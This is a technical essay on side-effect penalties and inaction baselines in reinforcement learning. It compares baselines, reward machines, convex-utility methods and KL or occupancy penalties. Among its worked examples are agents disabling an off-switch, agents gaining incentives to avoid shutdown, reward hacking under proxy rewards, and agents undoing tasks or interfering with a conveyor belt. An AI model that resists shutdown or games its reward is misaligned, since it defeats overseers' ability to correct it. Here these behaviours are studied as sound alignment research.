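Srivastava and colleagues classify penalties for deviating from a baseline as methods for Markovian side effects. This is correct for the stepwise baseline, but with the initial inaction baseline the penalty is non-Markovian, though in a different way from the puddles.

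A complete log of the car's journey contains the number of puddles, so a memory only has to preserve that number, but the log does not contain the baseline state. For example, one belt might drop its vase at step 4 while another carries it round forever. An agent that always lifts the vase off at once will have the same experiences with both belts, yet it should be penalized on only one of them. Adding more of the agent's history to the state therefore cannot identify the belt. Computing the penalty requires knowing what a no-op does, either from a model or because the agent has sometimes done nothing.

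Formally, both penalties are functions of history, at least in a deterministic world, because a history's first state and length determine the baseline state. But this function depends on the no-op dynamics. In a reward machine for coffee delivery, the transitions between memory states describe the task, while in one for an inaction baseline they describe how the world would change without the agent. Toro Icarte and colleagues' guarantees hold in both cases, but they assume the machine is given, and writing it is most of the work for a baseline penalty.

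This limits what algorithms for learning reward machines can contribute. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) uses a classic method called $L^*$, in which a learner chooses sequences of events and builds an automaton from the responses. The agent carries out each sequence in the environment, records the rewards, and can reset the world at any time. It uses the resulting machine until a reward contradicts it, then starts learning again. This method works only if something already supplies the correct rewards. A designer who can compute a baseline penalty already has a rollout that could serve as the memory. Learning might still find a smaller machine by merging memory states that make no difference to the reward.

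Recent work mostly makes reward machines easier to write and use. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) had a language model write machines from plain English task descriptions, such as "pick up the red box, then the green box". Its machines behaved exactly like those written by experts in 114 of 120 attempts, and in all 120 when it was given the experts' list of events. To write a machine for an inaction baseline, the model would also have to account for how the environment changes by itself, which the experiments did not test.

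Parac and colleagues also used the same model to detect events in images of the environment. Because the model makes mistakes, their agent keeps a probability for each memory state instead of assuming that one is correct. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer and a window, this raised the success rate from 59% to 98%. It helped less when the events were hard to see. In a task that involved closing and locking the drawer and window, the agent succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% when it received the true events. A machine for the hybrid baseline would have the same problem if it had to detect from images that a task was complete, because one false detection would restart the rollout in the wrong place. The machine for the initial inaction baseline reads no events, so it cannot make this error.

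Instead of using a machine, a designer could give the agent a neural network with its own memory, but such networks do not always learn what to remember. In one task from *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026), the agent has to look at an object, walk down a corridor and then choose the matching side of a junction. Three of the five types of network with memory did no better than chance until the agent received an extra reward for exploring. Keeping time for a baseline is probably easier to learn, since the agent doesn't have to explore to find anything. But a clock or a looping machine can easily supply the time directly, so there is little reason to make the network learn it.

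## Comparing with a sampled baseline state or scoring whole episodes

A clock, a paired state and a reward machine all track the state the baseline world would be in by now. In her July 2020 forum post, Krakovna suggested two ways to avoid this tracking. First, a designer could sample a single state from the no-op rollout and compare the agent's state with it throughout the episode. This penalty is easy to optimize but differs from the original. Second, the designer could penalize the agent only once, at the start of the episode, by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of no-ops. This can preserve the original penalty, but it needs a clock again.

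### One baseline state for the whole episode

In a deterministic world, let $b_k$ be the baseline state after $k$ no-ops, and let $w_k$ be the probability of drawing it. Averaged over the draw, the penalty for reaching $x$ is

$$c(x) = \beta \sum_k w_k\, d(x;\, b_k)$$

$c(x)$ is a fixed reward that depends only on the state, not on the time or the history, so Q-learning can optimize it without tracking the time. The designer needs only a list of baseline states.

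On the ten-step belt, an untouched vase is intact at steps 1 to 3 and broken at steps 4 to 10. If all ten steps are equally likely to be drawn, the vase in the drawn state is broken with probability 0.7. The agent's expected penalty is then 0.7 for each step with the vase intact and 0.3 for each step with it broken.

| Course of action | Original total | Total with a sampled baseline state |
|---|---|---|
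| Do nothing | 0 | 3 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.3 = 4.2 |
| Lift the vase off at once and keep it safe | 7 | 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 |
| Smash the vase with the first action | 3 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 |

The last two totals are the same as before because a vase that stays safe throughout differs from seven of the ten baseline states, regardless of their order. Doing nothing used to incur no penalty because the agent's vase broke at the same time as the baseline vase. It now incurs one because the sampled comparison doesn't depend on timing.

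As a result, the agent does better by breaking the vase than by doing nothing, a fault the original penalty didn't have. This is an interference incentive by Krakovna and colleagues' definition, though an odd one, because the agent hastens the default outcome instead of preventing it.

Other ways of drawing the state don't help. Let $q$ be the probability that the drawn vase is broken. The expected penalty per step is $q$ if the agent's vase is intact and $1-q$ if it is broken. The agent therefore minimizes the penalty by smashing the vase at once if $q$ is above one half, and by keeping it safe if $q$ is below one half. At exactly one half, every plan has an expected total penalty of 5, so the penalty doesn't affect the agent's choice. The same argument applies to any fixed penalty that depends only on whether the vase is whole after each step.

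A better deviation measure changes the fault but does not remove it. With relative reachability over the six conditions of the vase, as in the earlier calculation, the penalty is 1.11 for doing nothing, 1.49 for smashing the vase at once, and only 0.77 for lifting it off at the last moment. The agent now has a reason to rescue a vase that nobody asked it to save, which is ordinary interference.

How long a draw lasts also matters. If one draw holds for the whole episode, an agent with a memory can infer it from the penalties. The agent could leave the vase alone for one step, then smash it if the penalty was 1 or lift it to safety if the penalty was 0. Its total penalty would average 0.7, and it would smash 70% of the vases. An agent that acts on the state alone can't do this, and the designer can prevent it for agents with a memory too by redrawing at every step or by using the average $c(x)$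 as the penalty.

### One comparison at a random time

Flo objected that the single charge at the start of the episode depends on the agent's whole policy. Krakovna replied that one can sample a rollout instead of averaging over all of them. For example, one could pick a random whole number $N$, run the agent's policy and the no-op policy for $N$ steps each, and compare the resulting states. She acknowledged that this requires a complete model of the environment, whereas a no-op rollout requires only a partial one. Designers without a complete model could still use the sampled baseline state.

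This explains how to estimate the penalty, but not why a standard algorithm could optimize it. The reason is that the expected penalty is linear. Let $p_n$ be the probability that $N = n$, and let $\rho^\pi_n(x)$ be the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $x$ after $n$ steps. The expected penalty is

$$C(\pi) = \sum_n p_n \sum_x \rho^\pi_n(x)\, \beta\, d(x;\, b_n)$$

The policy affects this sum only through the probabilities $\rho^\pi_n(x)$, each of which is multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the policy. If we instead penalize the agent by $\beta\, p_n\, d(x; b_n)$ whenever it arrives in $x$ at step $n$, its expected total penalty is the same sum. The two penalties therefore agree for every policy, and the stepwise one is an ordinary reward once the state includes the step number. (If later rewards are discounted, the penalty at step $n$ has to be divided by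 $\gamma^{n-1}$.) If the baseline world is random, the same argument works with the average deviation over its possible states at step $n$ in place of $d(x; b_n)$.

This answers Flo's objection for the sampled form. The penalty depends on the whole policy, but so does every expected return, and standard methods handle this dependence because an expected return is linear in the same probabilities.

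On the belt, with $N$ uniform over steps 1 to 10, the three plans have expected penalties of 0, 0.7 and 0.3, a tenth of the original totals. For a discounted problem that goes on indefinitely, setting $N = n$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{n-1}$ makes the expected penalty $1-\gamma$ times the original discounted one. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method weights its comparisons the same way while the current task continues.

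The objection still applies if the agent receives the whole penalty at the first step. Q-learning attributes a reward to the action just taken and to earlier actions that led there. An agent that rescues a vase and smashes it later would have received the penalty before smashing it, so the value of smashing would never reflect the penalty. The agent has to receive the penalty at step $N$, when the comparison happens.

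Once it does, the agent may not need a complete model either, because every real episode is already a rollout of the agent's policy. The designer can draw $N$ in advance without revealing it to the agent, store the baseline states, and make the comparison at step $N$. Then only the no-op rollout has to come from a model or from an earlier episode without the agent.

However, sampling the time adds noise. Suppose the designer multiplies the penalty by ten to match the original totals. An agent that keeps the vase safe then receives a penalty of 10 in 70% of episodes and 0 in the rest, which averages 7 with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Applying the original penalty at every step instead always gives a total of 7. Sampling therefore makes sense mainly when each comparison takes a lot of computation.

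Rolling out the agent's own policy also avoids a problem with inaction rollouts. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the rollout assumes it does nothing after take-off. They recommend that future work use rollouts of other policies, such as the agent's current one. The whole-episode comparison includes the landing the agent would actually make.

### The distance between two averages

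Comparing with a sampled baseline state went wrong because it averaged many distances. A designer could instead take the distance between two averages. On the belt, the baseline vase is whole for 30% of its ten steps and broken for 70%. Suppose the penalty is ten times the absolute difference between the agent's share of whole steps and 0.3. The penalty is then 0 for doing nothing, 7 for keeping the vase safe and 3 for smashing it at once. These match the original totals, although this penalty doesn't compare the two worlds step by step.

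No fixed penalty on the vase's condition could do this, since under any such penalty one of the two interventions is at least as good as doing nothing. To state the general result, we need the occupancy measure, which *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines for a discounted problem as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. An ordinary expected return is the sum of these shares weighted by the rewards. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study objectives that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, such as its distance from a fixed target. They show that for some of these objectives no fixed reward has the same optimal policies. Every fixed reward has an optimal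 policy that never acts at random, but some convex objectives, such as visiting the states as evenly as possible, require randomness.

Adding memory doesn't always help. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. One objective they consider is to make an outcome happen with at least a given probability, with no credit for exceeding it. They prove that even a function that scores complete trajectories can't express this objective, because it would always reward raising the probability further. A designer who would tolerate a broken vase in 5% of episodes has this kind of objective, which no clock or reward machine can capture exactly, but a function of the occupancy measure can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable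 in general, though convexity is one restriction that makes them manageable.

### Optimizing a penalty that is not linear

Reinforcement learning with general utilities, also called convex reinforcement learning, replaces the fixed reward with one that changes during training. Zahavy and colleagues describe this as a game between an agent and a second player that sets the rewards. In one version, each round has three steps:

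1. Average the occupancy measures of all the policies so far.
2. Compute the slope of the objective at that average, which shows how much each state and action adds to the penalty at the margin, and use its negative as the reward.
3. Find the best policy for this reward with any standard algorithm, and add it to the collection.

Within a round, the reward is fixed and Markovian, so Q-learning applies. If both players use suitable methods, the average over $K$ rounds is within order $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the optimum. The agent can then pick one of the $K$ policies at random for each episode.

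In the belt example, let the penalty be the squared difference between the two shares, and suppose that the first policy keeps the vase safe. The average share of steps with a whole vase is 1, which is above 0.3, so the next reward is higher for a broken vase and the agent smashes it at once. Later policies do the same until the average drops below 0.3, when the reward is again higher for a whole vase. After ten rounds, the collection holds three policies that keep the vase safe and seven that smash it, so the average share is exactly 0.3 and the penalty is 0.

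The algorithm has found an optimal but terrible policy. The agent smashes the vase at once in 70% of episodes and interferes with the belt in all the others, yet its penalty is 0, the same as for doing nothing. The penalty compares averages over many episodes, so faults in opposite directions cancel out.

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) addresses this mismatch. It writes the usual objective as $f(\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho])$ and one that scores each episode separately as $\mathbb{E}[f(\hat\rho)]$, where $\hat\rho$ contains the shares from one episode. The two agree when $f$ is linear, as it is for ordinary rewards. On the belt, the unsquared penalty for the random mixture is 0 by the first formula and 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2 by the second. The penalty for doing nothing is 0 by both. *The Number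 of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also defines objectives for any number of episodes between one and infinity. For side effects, scoring each episode separately seems right, since a household whose vase is broken doesn't benefit from vases surviving in other households.

Scoring each episode separately leads back to state augmentation. Santos and colleagues show that the best policy may depend on the agent's history, so they add to the state a running record of the agent's visits, which makes the process an MDP again. This record can take very many values, so they plan ahead from the current situation with a tree search instead of filling in a table. They also show that ignoring everything after step $H$ worsens the objective by at most $8L\gamma^H$, where $L$ limits how fast $f$ can change. For $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound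 first falls below 0.01 at $H = 666$.

Another way to stop faults from cancelling is to compare the two worlds separately at each time step. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies objectives with a separate term for every step. One example is imitation learning, where the agent is penalized for the squared distance between its distribution over states and actions and an expert's. Replacing the expert with the do-nothing policy turns this into a side-effect penalty with the initial inaction baseline. The paper's algorithm uses the slope of the objective at the current policy as a temporary reward, improves the policy a little, then recomputes the slope.

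In the version that reuses old data, the number of episodes needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, plus an extra error that depends on the class of policies, grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. This matches the rate for ordinary rewards in similar settings, so the non-linear objective doesn't worsen the dependence on accuracy. The result assumes that known features describe how the environment changes, and that the slope for each state and action depends only on how often the agent visits that pair.

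With a deterministic baseline, the per-step comparison may not need the non-linear theory. If the baseline world is in state $b_n$ at step $n$, a simple distance such as half the sum of the absolute differences equals the probability that the agent's world is in a different state. This distance is linear in the agent's state probabilities, so an ordinary reward is enough if the state includes a clock. The non-linear theory becomes useful when the baseline world is random. Even then, matching the probabilities at every step doesn't guarantee that events match in any particular episode. Matching those events takes something like shared noise.

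A distance between distributions can also be an ordinary reward if the agent receives it for a single outcome. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. Some levels are partly random. To score an agent's side effects, the environment runs the board for 1,000 more steps after the episode and records how often each cell contains each type of life. It does the same for a board that the agent never touched, then computes the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the least effort needed to rearrange one into the other, counting both how much has to move and how far. Moving a pattern slightly therefore gives a smaller side-effect score than destroying it, a distinction that a squared distance between probabilities would miss.

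The score compares two distributions, but the agent's distribution depends only on the final board and later chance events. The score's expected value for a given level is therefore a function of the final board and the time, so an agent could receive it as a final reward. Wainwright and Eckersley advise against training on it, partly because the agent would learn the test's criteria instead of a general habit of avoiding side effects. Averaging over time works in their world because patterns settle down, repeat or regrow within far fewer than 1,000 steps. It would not work for the early part of the belt, where the vase breaks permanently.

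### A change in behaviour or a change in the world

The best-known penalty for departing from a reference policy comes from training language models. After developers fit a reward model to people's preferences, they train the language model to score well on it without moving too far from an earlier version of itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual penalty for each token, a word or piece of a word:

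$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token, $h_t$ is the prompt together with the response so far, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Averaged over the tokens $\pi$ might produce, this is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

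This penalty needs no baseline state, because it asks what the reference policy would do in the agent's actual situation. In that respect it resembles the stepwise baseline. It depends on the agent's own probabilities, so it isn't quite an ordinary reward, but the Bellman equation survives with one change. The value of the best action gives way to

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

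which is the most that the agent can get in $s$ after paying for the divergence.

The penalty measures a change in behaviour, which can be very different from a change in the world. Suppose a reference policy uses the left of two identical light switches 99% of the time. An agent that always uses the right one incurs a divergence of 4.6 for a single press, though the room looks the same either way. Now suppose the reference policy leaves a tap running with probability 0.1% per step, the agent does so with probability 2%, and the kitchen floods and stays flooded once this happens. Over 50 steps, the chance of a flood rises from 5% to 64%, while the total divergence averages only 1.3. Comparing the states that the two policies visit would penalize the flood but not the choice of switch.

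Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make this case for preventing reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its given reward but does badly by the designer's real aims. They assume that the given reward correlates with the true one in situations that a reference policy visits. The correlation can fail elsewhere, so the agent should be cautious about going there. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and this bound weakens as the agent's occupancy measure moves away from the reference policy's. They also show that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can provide such a bound in general.

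They tested both kinds of penalty using the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL when the agent does things that are rare under the reference policy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose (thousands) | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
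| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on visited states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Reference policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

In the glucose task, a policy that gives patients slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy takes similar actions, but glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences from the reference policy in action probabilities did no better there than the reference policy itself, while penalizing differences in visited states and actions did much better. In traffic control, however, the penalty on states alone did worse than the one on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

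The occupancy penalty isn't linear, so optimizing it also uses a reward that changes during training. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy, and subtract more reward where the two are easy to tell apart. They alternate between updating this network and updating the agent.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this approach gives weak protection in the worst case. Their agent maximizes its return under the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation $r$ with the given one. With the given reward $\tilde R$ rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximizes

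$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\tilde R]^2}$$

The subtraction under the root removes the part of the shift in visited states that directly serves the given reward, so the penalty covers only the rest. This is close to the original idea of a side effect as change beyond what the task requires. In five environments, agents trained with this penalty had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

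For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. Researchers who train models to reason disagree about whether the KL penalty is necessary. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 53.4% with it and 54.0% without it for one small model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty to stabilize training, but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. Each replacement removes the penalty for all earlier drift. That may be fine for stabilizing training, but it would defeat the purpose of a penalty meant to preserve the world as it was.

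Pure inaction cannot be the reference policy for KL or chi-squared divergence. A policy of always doing nothing gives every other action a probability of zero, so both divergences become infinite if the agent has any chance of acting. The bounds of Laidlaw and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues also assume that the agent takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, so their reference policies act, for instance by driving as people usually do. A designer who wants to compare with inaction needs either a distance that stays finite, such as the squared or earth mover's distance, or a reference policy that occasionally takes other actions.

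## Delayed effects and undoing: what a one-step comparison leaves out

The stepwise inaction baseline gives standard algorithms an ordinary reward to optimize, without requiring a clock, a second world or a finite memory. This helps only if the reward still discourages the side effects that worried the designer. It may not do so when the harm is delayed, as in the off-switch example from Turner and colleagues.

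### What disabling an off-switch costs

In that example, the penalty for disabling the off-switch is 1 under the one-step comparison and $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250, under a comparison with actual shutdown.

This gap can change what the agent does. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that the agent can get there only by disabling the switch. The scaling term is the value of doing nothing for one step, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ or 249, so the scaled one-step penalty for disabling is about 0.004. The last move is worth $1-\lambda$, as before, so the whole plan is worth about $1-\lambda$ and the agent carries it out whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. Inaction rollouts compare the agent with one that has shut down, so the scaled penalty is about 1 and the plan is worth about $1-2\lambda$. The agent then leaves the switch alone once $\lambda$ is above one half. Turner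 and colleagues' experiments used random auxiliary rewards, but the results fit this calculation. The agent with rollouts accepted shutdown at $\lambda = 0.67$, whereas model-free AUP did so only when $\lambda$ exceeded 1.

### Harm that has become the default

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect at the step that sets it in motion, but they give it no reason to stop the effect afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this in their 2020 paper with an agent that must open the door to leave a house and go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door on its way out.

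Let the penalty be 1 if the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty compares the final states of two inaction rollouts.

| Action | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, gains and losses | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Then leave it open | 0 | 0 | 1 on every step after the vase breaks |
| Or close it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

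Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not the vase ever breaks. One step later, the comparison starts with the door open. Doing nothing then leads to a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty. If only losses count, closing the door adds no penalty either, so the agent is indifferent between the two. If gains count too, closing the door adds another 1 to the penalty, because it saves a vase that breaks in the baseline. Under the initial inaction baseline, the door never opens and the vase stays whole, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

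The same thing happens in any deterministic world, where the penalty for doing nothing is always 0 and no action can have a lower one. From any state, then, the agent can avoid all further penalties by never acting again, whatever is about to happen and whoever caused it. This is desirable when somebody else is the cause, since the agent has no reason to interfere, but it is a defect when the agent is the cause. The penalty is the same in both cases because the stepwise baseline treats the agent's own past as part of the world. The penalty can still influence the first step. For example, if the house had a second door that closed by itself, the agent would use that one.

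In her forum post as Vika, Krakovna gives an example with higher stakes. An agent is rewarded for driving along a straight road to a destination. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps its speed by default. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. If the agent does nothing, the car will hit the pedestrian, so the agent has to brake and then accelerate again.

Adjusting the penalty weight $\beta$ does not help. Suppose that arriving is worth 1 and the collision counts as a deviation of 1. Staying parked is worth 0, and driving through is worth $1-\beta$ because the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it sets off. Braking for the pedestrian does not remove that penalty and delays the reward, so it is worth less than $1-\beta$. If $\beta$ is above 1 the agent never sets off, and if $\beta$ is below 1 it hits the pedestrian. With the initial inaction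 baseline, the car stays parked and the pedestrian is unharmed, so an agent that brakes incurs no penalty for the pedestrian. Any $\beta$ large enough to outweigh a short delay will then make it brake.

Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed comparing an AI's effects with a world in which nobody switched it on, commented that the case shows the stepwise penalty to be time-inconsistent. But the penalty is an ordinary reward, so the agent ranks complete plans consistently. Only the world used for comparison changes, so braking prevents a side effect relative to the parked car but is itself a side effect relative to the moving car. Armstrong also thought the example showed that an agent must know that killing a pedestrian is worse than making a pigeon fly off. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should handle this, since a death removes more options, and that her example concerned only the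 incentive to undo.

Another commenter, adamShimi, suggested comparing both outcomes with the current state. Killing the pedestrian would presumably count as a bigger change than braking, though adamShimi thought the door case was less clear. Turner answered that this baseline gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change. Turner instead suggested replacing the no-op with a simple trained policy that represents what should normally happen. A default driver that brakes at red lights would solve the pedestrian case, but the designer would first have to train one that does so reliably.

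### Undoing the task itself

The initial inaction baseline has the opposite fault. It gives the agent a reason to undo even effects the designer wanted, such as the rescue of the vase. Turner and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart.

The problem gets worse the longer the agent runs. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it never acted grows more and more different from the real one, until the comparison hardly seems relevant. Naiff and Goel add that late reversals can do serious harm, because people will have made decisions that depend on the change. Removing a footbridge the day after building it inconveniences few people, but a year later a school may have opened on the far side, with students who need the bridge to get there. Naiff and Goel consider short-term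 undoing mostly welcome, as when a robot that goes out for groceries closes the door behind it.

### What the gridworld tests compared

In their 2018 gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability (how hard it is to get back to the baseline state). Besides Sushi and Vase, they used the Box world, where the shortest path leaves a box stuck in a corner. Scores again run from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one.

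| World | Score with no penalty | Failures, starting state | Failures, initial inaction | Failures, stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | Relative reachability, attainable utility | None | None |
| Vase | 0.98 | None | Discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability, all measures that count gains; attainable utility counting only losses in some runs | None |
| Box | 0 | Unreachability | Unreachability | Unreachability |

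Only Box tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect. An agent without a penalty already does well in the other two worlds, so they test whether the penalty itself causes problems. The choice of baseline makes no difference in Box. Unreachability fails with all three baselines because every push is irreversible, so the penalty is at its maximum wherever the box ends up.

The evidence for preferring the stepwise baseline to the initial inaction baseline therefore comes from Vase alone, and even there the initial inaction baseline sometimes works. Relative reachability without discounting passes with this baseline if it counts only losses. An agent that has rescued the vase can still reach every state it could reach with a broken one, so it receives no penalty and has no reason to put the vase back. With discounting, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away, which creates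 a small penalty. This is enough to make the agent put the vase back because it has already collected its reward of 50 and moving doesn't reduce its reward. A modest negative reward for each move might have removed the incentive.

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP on five tasks, changing one feature at a time. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task. Causing the side effect took 2 points off its score, a penalty the agent did not observe. The side effect is pushing a crate into a corner in Options, bumping into a pacing person in Damage, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person in Interference. Correction is the off-switch task, and Offset is the vase rescue.

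| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, initial inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
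| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Model-free AUP fails Correction because it compares only one step, and relative reachability fails it because it counts only losses. Relative reachability also fails Offset, because of the initial inaction baseline used in this study. Neither of relative reachability's failures is evidence against reachability itself. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tasks with a stepwise baseline and absolute differences, but they did not run that version.

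The studies disagree about AUP with the starting state baseline. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch task, this combination disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues used the same task and found that none of the penalties with that baseline led the agent to disable the switch. They chose the best weight for each penalty from a range up to 300, which may account for the difference. Results from a single small world can depend on such choices as much as on the baseline.

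More importantly, neither study includes a task in which the agent should undo something. In Vase and Offset, undoing is the mistake. Correction involves a delayed effect, but the agent should avoid starting it. An agent could therefore pass all five of Turner and colleagues' tasks and still leave the door open or drive through the red light. Krakovna and colleagues' later paper did not train a stepwise agent on the door task either, but its world has only six states, so one can work out the incentive by hand. Such small worlds can't show how many real tasks resemble the door and how many resemble the vase. Success in them can also be accidental. Unreachability passes Sushi with the starting state baseline only because the agent can never restore the starting state, so the penalty never changes.

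The stepwise baseline is still in use. Tong and colleagues chose it in 2025, partly because it never penalizes inaction. For the same reason, an agent that leaves the door open gets no penalty for doing nothing while the vase breaks.

### Paying for every step on which the task is done

Krakovna concluded from the 2018 experiments that the stepwise baseline was better, but has since changed her mind. In the 2020 paper and the forum post, she recommends the initial inaction baseline, with the task reward used to separate good undoing from bad. Because the penalty specifies what the agent should not do, the reward has to specify what it should do, including keeping the results of the task. The designer should therefore reward every state in which the task is done, not just the moment of completing it.

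The Vase world's reward lacked this feature. Krakovna told AXRP that agents in the first version pushed the vase off the belt and back on. She prevented this by changing the world so that a vase put back on the belt moved ahead of the agent, which could never catch up. Even without a side-effect penalty, an agent would have had the same incentive to collect the reward repeatedly, so the task reward itself was faulty.

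In the earlier ten-step belt example, an untouched vase breaks after step 3. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of $\beta$ on each step when the vase is whole in only one of the two worlds. The table compares a single reward of 10 for lifting the vase off the belt with a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is whole. Its figures include the penalties.

| Course of action | Single reward of 10 | Reward of 1 per step |
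|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 3 |
| Lift the vase off at once and keep it safe | $10 - 7\beta$ | $10 - 7\beta$ |
| Lift it off at once, then smash it with the fourth action | 10 | 3 |

With the single reward, smashing the rescued vase is best for every positive $\beta$. With the reward per step, keeping the vase safe is best when $\beta$ is below 1. If $\beta$ is above 1, the agent does just as well by not rescuing the vase. Any penalty weak enough to make the rescue worthwhile therefore also makes keeping the vase worthwhile.

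Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. The first is that states in which the task is done can still involve side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent undoing may also make the agent accept them. This is less of a problem if the agent can keep the task done without the side effect, because the penalty for the extra deviation is the same however large the reward is. It matters when avoiding the side effect means leaving the task undone for a while, because the agent then gives up the reward on each of those steps.

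Second, many tasks have no distinct finished state and instead give rewards at various points. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a new reason to avoid shutdown. At a discount factor of 0.996, an endless reward of 1 per step is worth 250, all of which the agent loses if someone switches it off. An agent with a single reward loses nothing if it is switched off after collecting that reward. A penalty that counts gains would discourage avoiding shutdown, but it would have to outweigh the whole stream of rewards.

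How much the designer has to know depends on the task. For the shopping trip, a reward for having the groceries is enough. That reward doesn't depend on the door, so the agent gets no reward for leaving it open. For the vase, the designer must know that the purpose of lifting it off the belt is to keep it from breaking.

Longer chains of consequences are harder to handle. Daniel Filan, interviewing Krakovna, asked about an AI that finds a cure for cancer. The cured patients live longer and do things they would not have done in the baseline world. These are all deviations, and the agent has a reason to reverse any that the reward does not cover. Krakovna agreed that specifying all the good consequences would be difficult, and said that this might require information about human preferences. The penalty was meant to work so that the designer would not have to list every bad effect, but this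 baseline may require a list of good effects instead.

### Restarting the comparison

If there is no suitable state-based reward, Vika's forum post suggests the hybrid baseline, which restarts the inaction rollout at every task reward. The reward serves as a sign that the changes so far belong to the task. Until the next reward, the comparison still runs from an earlier starting point, so an agent that opens the door on its way to the shop has a reason to close it.

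The timing of the reward can make this fail. Suppose the agent reaches the shop at step 3 and the wind breaks the vase at step 5. When the reward arrives, the vase is whole in both the actual and baseline worlds, and the restarted baseline includes the open door, so the agent is never penalized for the broken vase. Krakovna therefore adds inaction rollouts wherever the baseline restarts and at the end of the episode. The agent is then penalized at step 3 for the coming breakage, which gives it a reason to close the door before reaching the shop.

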